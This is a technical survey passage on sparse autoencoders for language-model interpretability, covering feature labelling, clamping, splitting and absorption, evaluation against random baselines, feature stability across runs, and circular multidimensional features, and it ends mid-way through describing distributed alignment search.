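A JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 turns an input of 0.9 into 0 and leaves an input of 1.1 unchanged. An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −1 would also output 0 for 0.9, but it would reduce 1.1 to 0.1. The penalty for a JumpReLU autoencoder is usually $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_0$, where $\lVert f \rVert_0$ (or L0) is the number of active features, regardless of their strength. This number changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope for training to follow, and researchers use a smoothed estimate of the slope near the threshold instead. McDougall and colleagues penalised the squared distance from a target number of active features, which let them choose the sparsity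 in advance. They also penalised features that fire too often, and eliminated all those active on more than 10% of tokens.

### From numbered features to named ones

As with neurons, researchers begin by reading the passages on which a feature is most active. Shu and colleagues describe a refinement that deletes tokens from each passage as long as at least half of the activation remains, which removes context unrelated to the feature.

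The passages that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. One feature that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% at the feature's weakest activations and 98% above an activation of 5. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from the whole range of activations when they compared features with neurons. On the rubric mentioned earlier, the median feature scored 12 out of 14, compared with 0 for the median neuron.

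There are too many features for people to describe them all, so a language model has to write most of the descriptions, which then have to be tested for accuracy. Bricken and colleagues had Claude describe a feature and then, using only the description, predict the feature's activation on each token of 60 short snippets. They scored the description by the rank correlation between predicted and true activations. McDougall and colleagues used the simpler test described earlier for neurons, in which a model judges from the description which passages activate the feature. Features that fired rarely tended to score slightly better.

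A feature can also be described by its output, meaning the tokens it promotes. Multiplying the decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, gives these tokens. Shu and colleagues cite work in which such descriptions were more useful than input-based ones for controlling the text a model writes. However, some common words have large output vectors and can appear in the lists for many unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues used outputs to check descriptions based on inputs. They gave Claude a description of a feature or neuron and asked it to pick out the tokens promoted by that feature or neuron from a list where half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons.

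A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip the descriptions and match features to labelled data. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, runs examples with and without the concept through the encoder and picks the features whose average activations differ most. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained 26 linear probes on Gemma-2-2B, one for each letter a word can start with. For each letter, they took the feature whose encoder vector had the highest cosine similarity with the probe. One or two features usually stood out clearly. But matching always returns a best candidate, even when no feature in the dictionary is a good match, so the label still needs testing.

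### Clamping a feature

To test what a feature does, researchers clamp it, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value while the model runs. They can't simply give the model the decoder's output, because the reconstruction is imperfect and replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$ would change the model's behaviour before anyone touched the feature. The solution is to compute the reconstruction error $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$ and add it back afterwards. If clamping changes feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $c$, the new activation is

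$$x' = \hat{x} + (c - f_i)\,d_i + \varepsilon = x + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

With the three-vector dictionary, the activation (2, 0.3) has the code (2, 0, 0), the reconstruction (2, 0) and the error (0, 0.3). Clamping the first feature to 5 gives (5, 0.3), and clamping it to zero gives (0, 0.3). When $c$ equals the feature's current value, the activation doesn't change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) decodes only the change in the features and adds it to the model's activation, which has the same effect without computing the error.

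Clamping thus steers the model along the feature's decoder vector by the amount needed to bring the feature to the chosen value. Bricken and colleagues clamped the Arabic-script feature to its highest observed value after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, and the model's continuations changed in line with the feature's description. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic clamped a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

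Adding the reconstruction error back ensures that the edit to the feature is the only change to the activations, but the error may contain part of the same concept. If the model still uses a concept after a researcher sets its feature to zero, the remaining information about the concept may be in the error or in other features.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary often has several features for a concept that a smaller one represents with one. In Bricken and colleagues' dictionary of 512 features, one feature fired on all base64 text. Their dictionary of 4,096 features had three base64 features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps predict the next token because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The third fired on strings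 that encode ordinary text, which the researchers recognised only after decoding them.

Some features both split and merge as dictionary size increases, so splitting doesn't always form a tree. One of the larger dictionaries contained over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in contexts such as mathematics or machine learning. Each feature raised the predicted probability of the nouns that usually follow "the" in its field.

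Chanin and colleagues use probes to measure splitting. In one dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one feature fired on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with an uppercase "L". A probe that could use both features recognised the letter much better than a probe that could use only one. They treat this kind of jump as a sign of a split.

These features are still easy to interpret, and a finer dictionary may be more useful for some purposes. But there may be no correct number of features to look for. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reveal a definite set of "true" features, but they also consider the possibility that some concepts vary continuously. In that case, larger dictionaries could keep splitting features indefinitely to cover the same curved shape.

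### Absorption

Absorption is worse, because it leaves gaps in a feature that otherwise looks reliable. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma-2-2B that fires on tokens starting with S, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", where another feature, which fires on variants of that word, fires instead.

This second feature's decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the decoder vector, ablating what was left had no significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the first-letter information.

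The sparsity penalty favors this solution. Let $s$ and $w$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "the word short", so that the activation at "short" is $s + w$. With one feature for each vector, both features must be active at 1, and the L1 penalty is $2\lambda$. If the decoder vector of the "short" feature becomes $(s + w)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone can reconstruct the activation equally well with a value of 1.41, which lowers the L1 penalty to $1.41\lambda$. A penalty that counts active features would also be lower, because only one feature is active.

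Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a simulation with four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, more general one, the encoder stopped detecting the general feature whenever the specific one was present, and the direction learned for the specific feature absorbed the general feature's direction. They found the same absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

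Matryoshka autoencoders make absorption more costly. They order the features and require the first few hundred, say, to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first few thousand, and finally the whole dictionary:

$$L = \sum_{k} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_k} \rVert^2 + \text{sparsity penalty}$$

Here $\hat{x}_{1:m_k}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_k$ features only. Suppose "starts with S" is in the smallest group and "short" is not. At the word "short", the smallest group has a squared error of 1 if the S feature fires and 2 if it doesn't. With a small $\lambda$, this extra error outweighs the reduction in the penalty from absorption. General features also tend to be in the early groups, because those groups have to reconstruct as much as possible with few features. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* reports using a version of this loss, which reduces absorption but doesn't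 eliminate it.

### Dead features and the unexplained residue

Some features stop firing during training. If a feature's encoder gives a negative number on every input, ReLU blocks the training signal as well as the output, so the feature cannot recover. In Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

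To remedy this, they restarted dead features four times during training. They picked inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly, pointed each dead feature's decoder vector at one of them, and gave the feature a weak encoder vector so that it would not disrupt the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which counts a feature as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens, adds an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. This loss eliminated almost all dead features. *Qwen-Scope* uses the same loss with a weight of 1/32 and also reports very few dead features.

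No dictionary reconstructs activations perfectly. To judge how much the missing part matters, researchers often calculate how much of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions the reconstruction preserves. With $L_0$ for the loss when the layer's output is set to zero, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ for the loss with the reconstruction and $L_M$ for the original model's loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L_M}$$

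If the model's loss is 4.00 with the layer deleted, 3.21 with the layer replaced by the dictionary's reconstruction, and 3.00 with the layer intact, the reconstruction removes 79% of the loss added by deletion. Bricken and colleagues got this figure for their main dictionary, and the one with 131,072 features reached 94.5%. Deleting a whole layer harms the model so much that a high percentage can still leave considerable damage.

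The missing part includes features as well as noise. McDougall and colleagues point out that small dictionaries completely miss some features that larger ones find, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem. They finished training some of their autoencoders with a short stage that also penalised the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction, to favour features that affect the output.

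### From 2023 to the suites of 2026

Olshausen and Field applied sparse coding to vision in the 1990s, and later researchers used it on word embeddings. In autumn 2023, two groups, Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues, showed that sparse autoencoders could find features in small transformers that were easier to interpret than neurons. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. The same year, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope released open autoencoders for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, which researchers elsewhere could use instead of training their own.

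Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, dates from December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions, with JumpReLU dictionaries of up to a million features. Google DeepMind recommends looking for features related to a behaviour with the residual-stream autoencoders that have about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. *Qwen-Scope* offers TopK autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 50 or 100 features active per token. Its dictionaries for the mixture-of-experts models in this group have up to 128,000 features.

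Both suites describe the contents of an activation. For tracing how a model computes something, many researchers now use transcoders, which read the input of an MLP and predict its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) + b_d + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The optional last term handles the linear part of the MLP's computation. With attention patterns held fixed, a transcoder feature's direct effect on a feature in a later layer is linear, so a researcher can calculate it from the weights and activations. In cross-layer transcoders, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs. McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders need fewer features to account for a given share of a prediction's causes. Gemma Scope 2 includes ordinary transcoders for all its models and cross-layer ones for the two smallest. A recent variant, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), divides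 a limited number of active features among layers as needed.

It is less clear how much transcoders add to the neurons they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the same MLPs. In the late layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, 37% of the features had encoder and decoder vectors that closely matched a single neuron, and those features made up 83% of all activations. They also kept only the strongest neurons in a layer and corrected their output with one trained linear map. This preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, even though it reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders learn evidently improves the reconstruction but has little effect on the model's predictions. The features that match no neuron also vary more between training runs, which raises doubts about how far a dictionary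 reflects the model.

Laboratories differ on how much more to invest in sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind has made basic research on them a lower priority, although it still releases them. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented early work from its fellows programme on "turn-averaged" autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, replaces the dictionary with text. One language model writes a description of an activation, another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. The descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variance and need no separate labelling step. They also contain invented details. For example, the description for a passage about a historical dynasty may mention a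 particular king who does not appear in the text.

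## Do SAE features reflect the model? Tests with known answers and random baselines

Nobody has a list of the features that a real language model uses, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against one. They rely on indirect measures, many of them collected in a benchmark suite called SAEBench. Explained variance and description scores, both covered earlier, are the most common. Sparse probing, described earlier for neurons, here trains a probe on the single feature whose average activation differs most between examples with and without a known concept. In causal editing, researchers transfer feature values from one input to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

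A dictionary might score well on all of these measures without containing the model's own features. Researchers have tested this by making synthetic activations from features they chose, and by randomising parts of the autoencoder or the language model to see whether the scores fall.

### Synthetic activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random vectors of length one in 100 dimensions and combined them into activations:

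$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for feature $i$, $b_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength, usually close to 1. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had the correct dictionary size and sparsity. A true feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest decoder vector was above 0.8.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which lets the number of active features vary between inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore explain most of the variance while containing almost none of the correct feature vectors.

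In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active on about 3 inputs in a million and the most common on about 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features. Three other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common, with an explained variance of 0.71. With these frequencies, the top 9% of features account for about 59% of feature activations, and the top 43% for nearly 99%. Missing the rest barely affects the reconstruction, so training does little to make an SAE learn them, though a researcher may need one of them.

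The synthetic task is probably harder than the real one in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. Random vectors in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features of strength 1 shift the reading of any other feature by about 0.45. About 40 inactive features would then have readings above 1, even if the encoder used the true vectors. The paper's main experiments on a real model have 160 active features and a dictionary of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, for which the same calculation gives about 5 such inactive features. However, TopK succeeds when features are equally common, so this difficulty can be overcome.

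The features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest decoder vector was 0.64 for TopK with 20 active features and 0.83 with 100. For the other designs it was between 0.31 and 0.50, even though they explained 77–89% of the variance.

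### Dictionaries with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders alongside versions in which some vectors stayed at or near their random starting values. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active features:

| Dictionary | What stays random | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
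| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | Decoder vectors | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Decoder vectors, which may turn by up to 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder vectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary reports scores of 0.69 versus 0.72 on sparse probing, 0.73 versus 0.72 on causal editing and 0.87 versus 0.90 on descriptions. It concludes that good scores on these measures are not enough to show that a dictionary contains meaningful features.

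That conclusion seems right, but the paper goes too far in saying that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders. Its summary gives the probing score for the frozen decoder and the editing score for the soft-frozen one. On each measure, the other baseline doesn't come as close to the trained autoencoders. The paper also reports 30 significance tests covering two autoencoder designs and three layers in two models. Fully trained autoencoders were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Each variant had only three training runs, so the remaining cases are weak evidence that there is no difference.

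An edit that does nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, because the score averages how well the edit changes the intended attribute (0) and how well it preserves the others (1). The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore much closer to no effect than to the trained dictionary's 0.72. At the other two layers, fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51–0.53, and one frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance scored 0.485. The scores at those layers are similar mostly because the edits did very little with any dictionary.

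Description scores depend on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so it isn't surprising that many of their features are easy to describe. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better test of this measure, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is the hardest baseline to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of its 73,728 vectors can reach a given direction is below 1 in $10^{315}$. But a vector can carry a lot of information about a direction without reaching it. A vector that starts perpendicular to a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with it after turning by 37 degrees, whereas the cosine between random vectors in 2,304 dimensions is typically 0.02 in magnitude.

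Several such vectors can also combine to approximate a concept's direction. Suppose four features have decoder vectors $0.8\,r_i + 0.6\,v$, where $v$ is the concept's direction and the $r_i$ are random starting vectors, all perpendicular to one another and to $v$. If the four fire together, their sum is $2.4\,v$ plus a random part of length 1.6, and its cosine with $v$ is 0.83. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal. A stricter limit of 18 degrees allows much less of this, yet the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64. The results under the stricter limit are better evidence for the paper's claim that the measures are too easy to satisfy.

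If a random dictionary passes a test, the test can't distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones. This doesn't show that a trained dictionary's features are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues accept this and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing scores on each measure separately.

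### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used labels to build a dictionary for one well-understood task and compared autoencoders with it. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that the attention heads involved use three attributes: the name to predict, the repeated name and the order of the two. For each value of each attribute, the researchers computed a vector such as

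$$u_{\text{answer}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{answer} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where $a$ is the activation. The overall average plus three of these vectors approximates the activation for any sentence. To change the answer from Mary to Alice, one subtracts the Mary vector and adds the Alice vector. An edit counts as accurate if the model's next word is the same as when it receives the activation from a real sentence with Alice in Mary's place.

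For the autoencoders, Makelov and colleagues searched for one feature to remove and one to add. They also measured how much of the activation the removed feature accounted for. Without this check, a dictionary with one feature for each complete combination of names and order would pass, because swapping a single feature would replace all of that information at once. TopK autoencoders came close to the supervised dictionary, as did gated autoencoders, which determine separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty did much worse.

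An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder also did significantly worse, so the trained decoder vectors mattered here. Makelov and colleagues allowed only two features to change, while Korznikov and colleagues' editing test lets many change together, which may help random vectors combine into a useful edit.

Their best autoencoders trained only on sentences of this type, which is an easier job than general-purpose autoencoders have. ReLU autoencoders trained on ordinary web text did worse. At one attention head, even the task-specific ReLU autoencoders found features for no more than 22 of the 216 repeated names at any dictionary size and penalty the researchers tried, though they found one for almost every name to predict. The supervised vectors for the repeated names were somewhat shorter than those for the names to predict. When the researchers shrank the latter, more features for the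 repeated names appeared, so small differences in vector length can determine which concepts an autoencoder finds.

### Separating labelled concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, also used labels, but asked how well individual features distinguish known concepts. For one unit and $k$ concepts, let $p_i$ be the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $i$, and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions. With $H$ for entropy in bits, the score is

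$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An on-off unit that fires on 80% of sports stories and 20% of business stories scores 0.53.

On Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features had a higher average over all units than the model's own activations on all five datasets. For news topics, the average was 0.37 for the model's activations, 0.65 for a dictionary of about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one of about 65,000. For emotions, the increase was smaller, from 0.32 to 0.43 and 0.45.

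The units the paper calls neurons are coordinates of the model's hidden state, so the comparison doesn't show that features are better than MLP neurons. The score also counts a unit as perfectly separated if all its activations come from one concept, so a feature that fires only once in a dataset automatically gets a 1. This could explain some of the advantage of large, sparse dictionaries. Scores of this kind are also limited because they need concept labels from outside the model, as *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) points out.

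Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to erase concepts, and found that the benefit of using autoencoder features instead of the model's coordinates depended on the editing method. They measured how much more accuracy fell on the target concept than on the others. Their own method, which reduces an activation in proportion to the probability that it came from the target concept, worked better with features in 38 of 40 comparisons. An existing method that also dampens activations worked better with features in all 40, but setting the relevant units to zero worked better with features in only 19 of 40.

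### Autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature.

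In many settings, especially with the larger models, these judgements were about as accurate for the random copies as for the trained model. They were close to chance only in a control that replaced each token's embedding with new random noise each time the token appeared.

Descriptions of a random network's features can be accurate because the network still responds consistently to the same token. An autoencoder can learn a feature that fires on "the", for example, and a language model can describe it correctly. A high score shows that a feature has a recognisable trigger, but not that training created the feature. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is zero if only one token does. This entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as expected if features became more abstract, but stayed low in the random copies.

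Defenders of sparse autoencoders have mostly disputed how much this result implies. A comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers consider the result valid but think the method of writing and scoring descriptions explains part of it. Heap and colleagues themselves cite evidence that autoencoders find much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

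### Different runs, different features

If a dictionary lists a model's true features, training it again from another random start should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximise total similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

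By this standard, two TopK dictionaries of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it.

Features that recurred in more runs had better description scores on average, but some features that did not recur were also easy to describe. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. A single run evidently misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

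Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed reply. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature came back:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{other runs with a decoder vector of cosine} \geq 0.7 \text{ to feature } i}{95}$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models and dictionary sizes differ, and the test leaves out encoder vectors.

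Removing the unstable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their firing less often. Many unstable features responded to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable ones.

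Unstable features also tended to lie in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and that part was similar from run to run. The three-vector dictionary in the previous section shows how this can happen. Turning its vectors by 60 degrees gives another dictionary for the same plane, but each new vector has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so none of them match. In a simulation, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The simulation shows that a shared subspace is enough to produce unstable features, but not that it explains all of them in real models. Curved representations could cause a similar ambiguity.

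Stability distinguished a trained network from a random one. On a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although description scores could remain high. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) make the case for consistency in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. More consistent autoencoders can explain less of the variance, however. With about 60 active features, ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this tradeoff by pooling features from several runs, starting a new dictionary from the most stable ones and training it briefly.

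A stable feature can still be wrong. Absorption, for example, results from the sparsity penalty and the way concepts occur together, which are the same in every run. Retraining could therefore reproduce the same gap in a feature.

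## Subspaces: variables that need several dimensions

Some variables occupy a plane of activation space. The standard example is the day of the week. Such variables may be one reason sparse autoencoder features can differ between training runs.

Suppose a network stored the day as a position along one direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday would be as far apart as possible, and two days after Saturday would be 7, which isn't a day. The network would need an extra step to jump back to the start. A circle avoids this problem. If day $k$ sits at

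$$c(k) = \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big)$$

then moving forward one day is a rotation by about 51.4 degrees. Saturday ($k = 5$) is at (−0.223, −0.975). Two days later means rotating by 102.9 degrees:

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.223 & -0.975 \\ 0.975 & -0.223 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} -0.223 \\ -0.975 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is Monday. The first coordinate alone can't identify the day, since Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.623. A direction at another angle can give all seven days different readings, but the reading then rises between some neighbouring days and falls between others.

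The circle is still linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) separates two claims within the linear representation hypothesis: that each concept has a single direction, and that an activation is a sparse sum of concepts. The weekday circle contradicts only the first. The paper keeps the sparse sum but lets each term have several dimensions, $x = \sum_i V_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is a short list of numbers and the columns of the matrix $V_i$ span that concept's subspace.

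### When a plane is one feature and when it is two

Any two directions span a plane, so finding a plane doesn't show that a variable needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into parts $a$ and $b$ such that either $a$ and $b$ are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or the inputs fall into two separate groups and $b$ is constant in one of them. A code with one direction per breed of dog meets the second condition, because only one breed's direction is active at a time. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift produces such a split.

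Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

$S$ is the information, in bits, that the two parts share under the rotation that minimizes it. For a two-dimensional feature, $M_\epsilon$ is the largest fraction of points that lie close to a single line. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

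Taking the minimum over rotations matters because coordinates that depend on each other can become independent when rotated. Suppose four equally common seasons sit at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The two coordinates share one bit of information, because exactly one of them is zero at each point. Rotating by 45 degrees turns the points into the corners of an upright square, where the coordinates are independent, so $S$ is 0. Four seasons on a circle are therefore two independent yes-or-no features. For the weekdays in GPT-2, $S$ was 0.95 bits, and $M_\epsilon$ was 0.475 with $\epsilon = 0.1$. Seven evenly spaced points on a circle would give an $M_\epsilon$ of 0.29, because no line passes through more than two of them, so the real weekdays form a much less regular shape.

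### Finding the circles and moving a day along them

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. An ordinary autoencoder tends to cover a plane with many similar vectors, so they grouped decoder vectors by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the principal components. In GPT-2 they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in the correct order. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a combination of the two scores, though months dropped to 105th when the scores were combined differently. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

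They then tested whether models use the circles. The prompts were sums such as "Two days from Monday is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the day sums and 143 of the month sums right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic with it.

For the other two models, the researchers projected the activations at the day's token onto five principal components and fitted a linear map from these to $c(k)$. They moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and continued the run. They then measured how far the model's preference shifted from the original answer to the answer for the new day. In early layers, the shift was almost as large as when they replaced the entire activation,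 and usually larger than when they replaced only the five components. Setting the rest to its average removes any other copy of the day that could counteract the edit, so the experiment shows that the circle is enough to determine the answer, though the model may normally use other information as well.

Two further results support the idea that the angle represents the day of the week. When the researchers placed points throughout the plane in Mistral, including inside and outside the circle, the model's answer varied with the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" also fell on the side of Monday nearest to Tuesday.

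The autoencoder's plane was more robust than one fitted directly, though edits in it were somewhat weaker at layer 8 of Mistral, shifting the preference by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the directly fitted plane. When the researchers reused both layer-8 planes at layer 6, edits in the autoencoder's plane still shifted the preference by 2.32, while edits in the directly fitted plane had almost no effect. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

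### Dictionaries made of subspaces

Grouping decoder vectors recovers a plane only after an autoencoder has broken it into pieces. In June 2026, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed learning the subspaces directly. Their design, SASA, gives each feature a block of $r$ decoder vectors instead of one:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_{k \in T} D_k E_k h$$

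Here $E_k h$ is a vector of $r$ numbers for block $k$, and $T$ contains the $s$ blocks with the longest vectors. If a block with $r = 2$ captures the weekday circle, its vector is (1, 0) on Monday and (−0.223, −0.975) on Saturday. Both vectors have length 1, so the same block can be active on every day. A penalty on the singular values of $D_k E_k$ helps keep blocks from using more dimensions than necessary.

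Dalili and Mahdavi prove that if a single feature is spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, and the blocks are wide enough, the best solution under a suitable penalty puts the whole feature in one block. Real activations contain many features at once and are less regular, so the experiments matter more. When every design was trained on the same data, SASA explained 98.9% of the variance at layer 7 of GPT-2, compared with 99.3% for TopK, and their description scores were almost the same. SASA's rate of feature absorption was 4.6%, compared with TopK's 11.4%. Dalili and Mahdavi also report a much larger gap, 6.6% against 37.2%. That is weaker evidence for the design because the other autoencoder was trained elsewhere on twice as many tokens.

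One GPT-2 block with six decoder vectors responded to days, months, years and seasons, while the earlier dictionary had spread days, months and years over 35 features. The block is more compact, but it merges variables that Engels and colleagues found on separate circles. Researchers still have to work out how the values are arranged inside it. Dalili and Mahdavi leave steering with these blocks to future work.

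### Distributed alignment search

A researcher who has a hypothesis about how a model solves a task can search for the subspace that plays a particular role in the hypothesized solution. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) for this purpose.

The hypothesis takes the form of a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable of interest, and starts with some rotation $R$ of the activation space. The model then processes two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher rotates both activations, copies the $k$ chosen coordinates from the source into the base, and rotates the result back:

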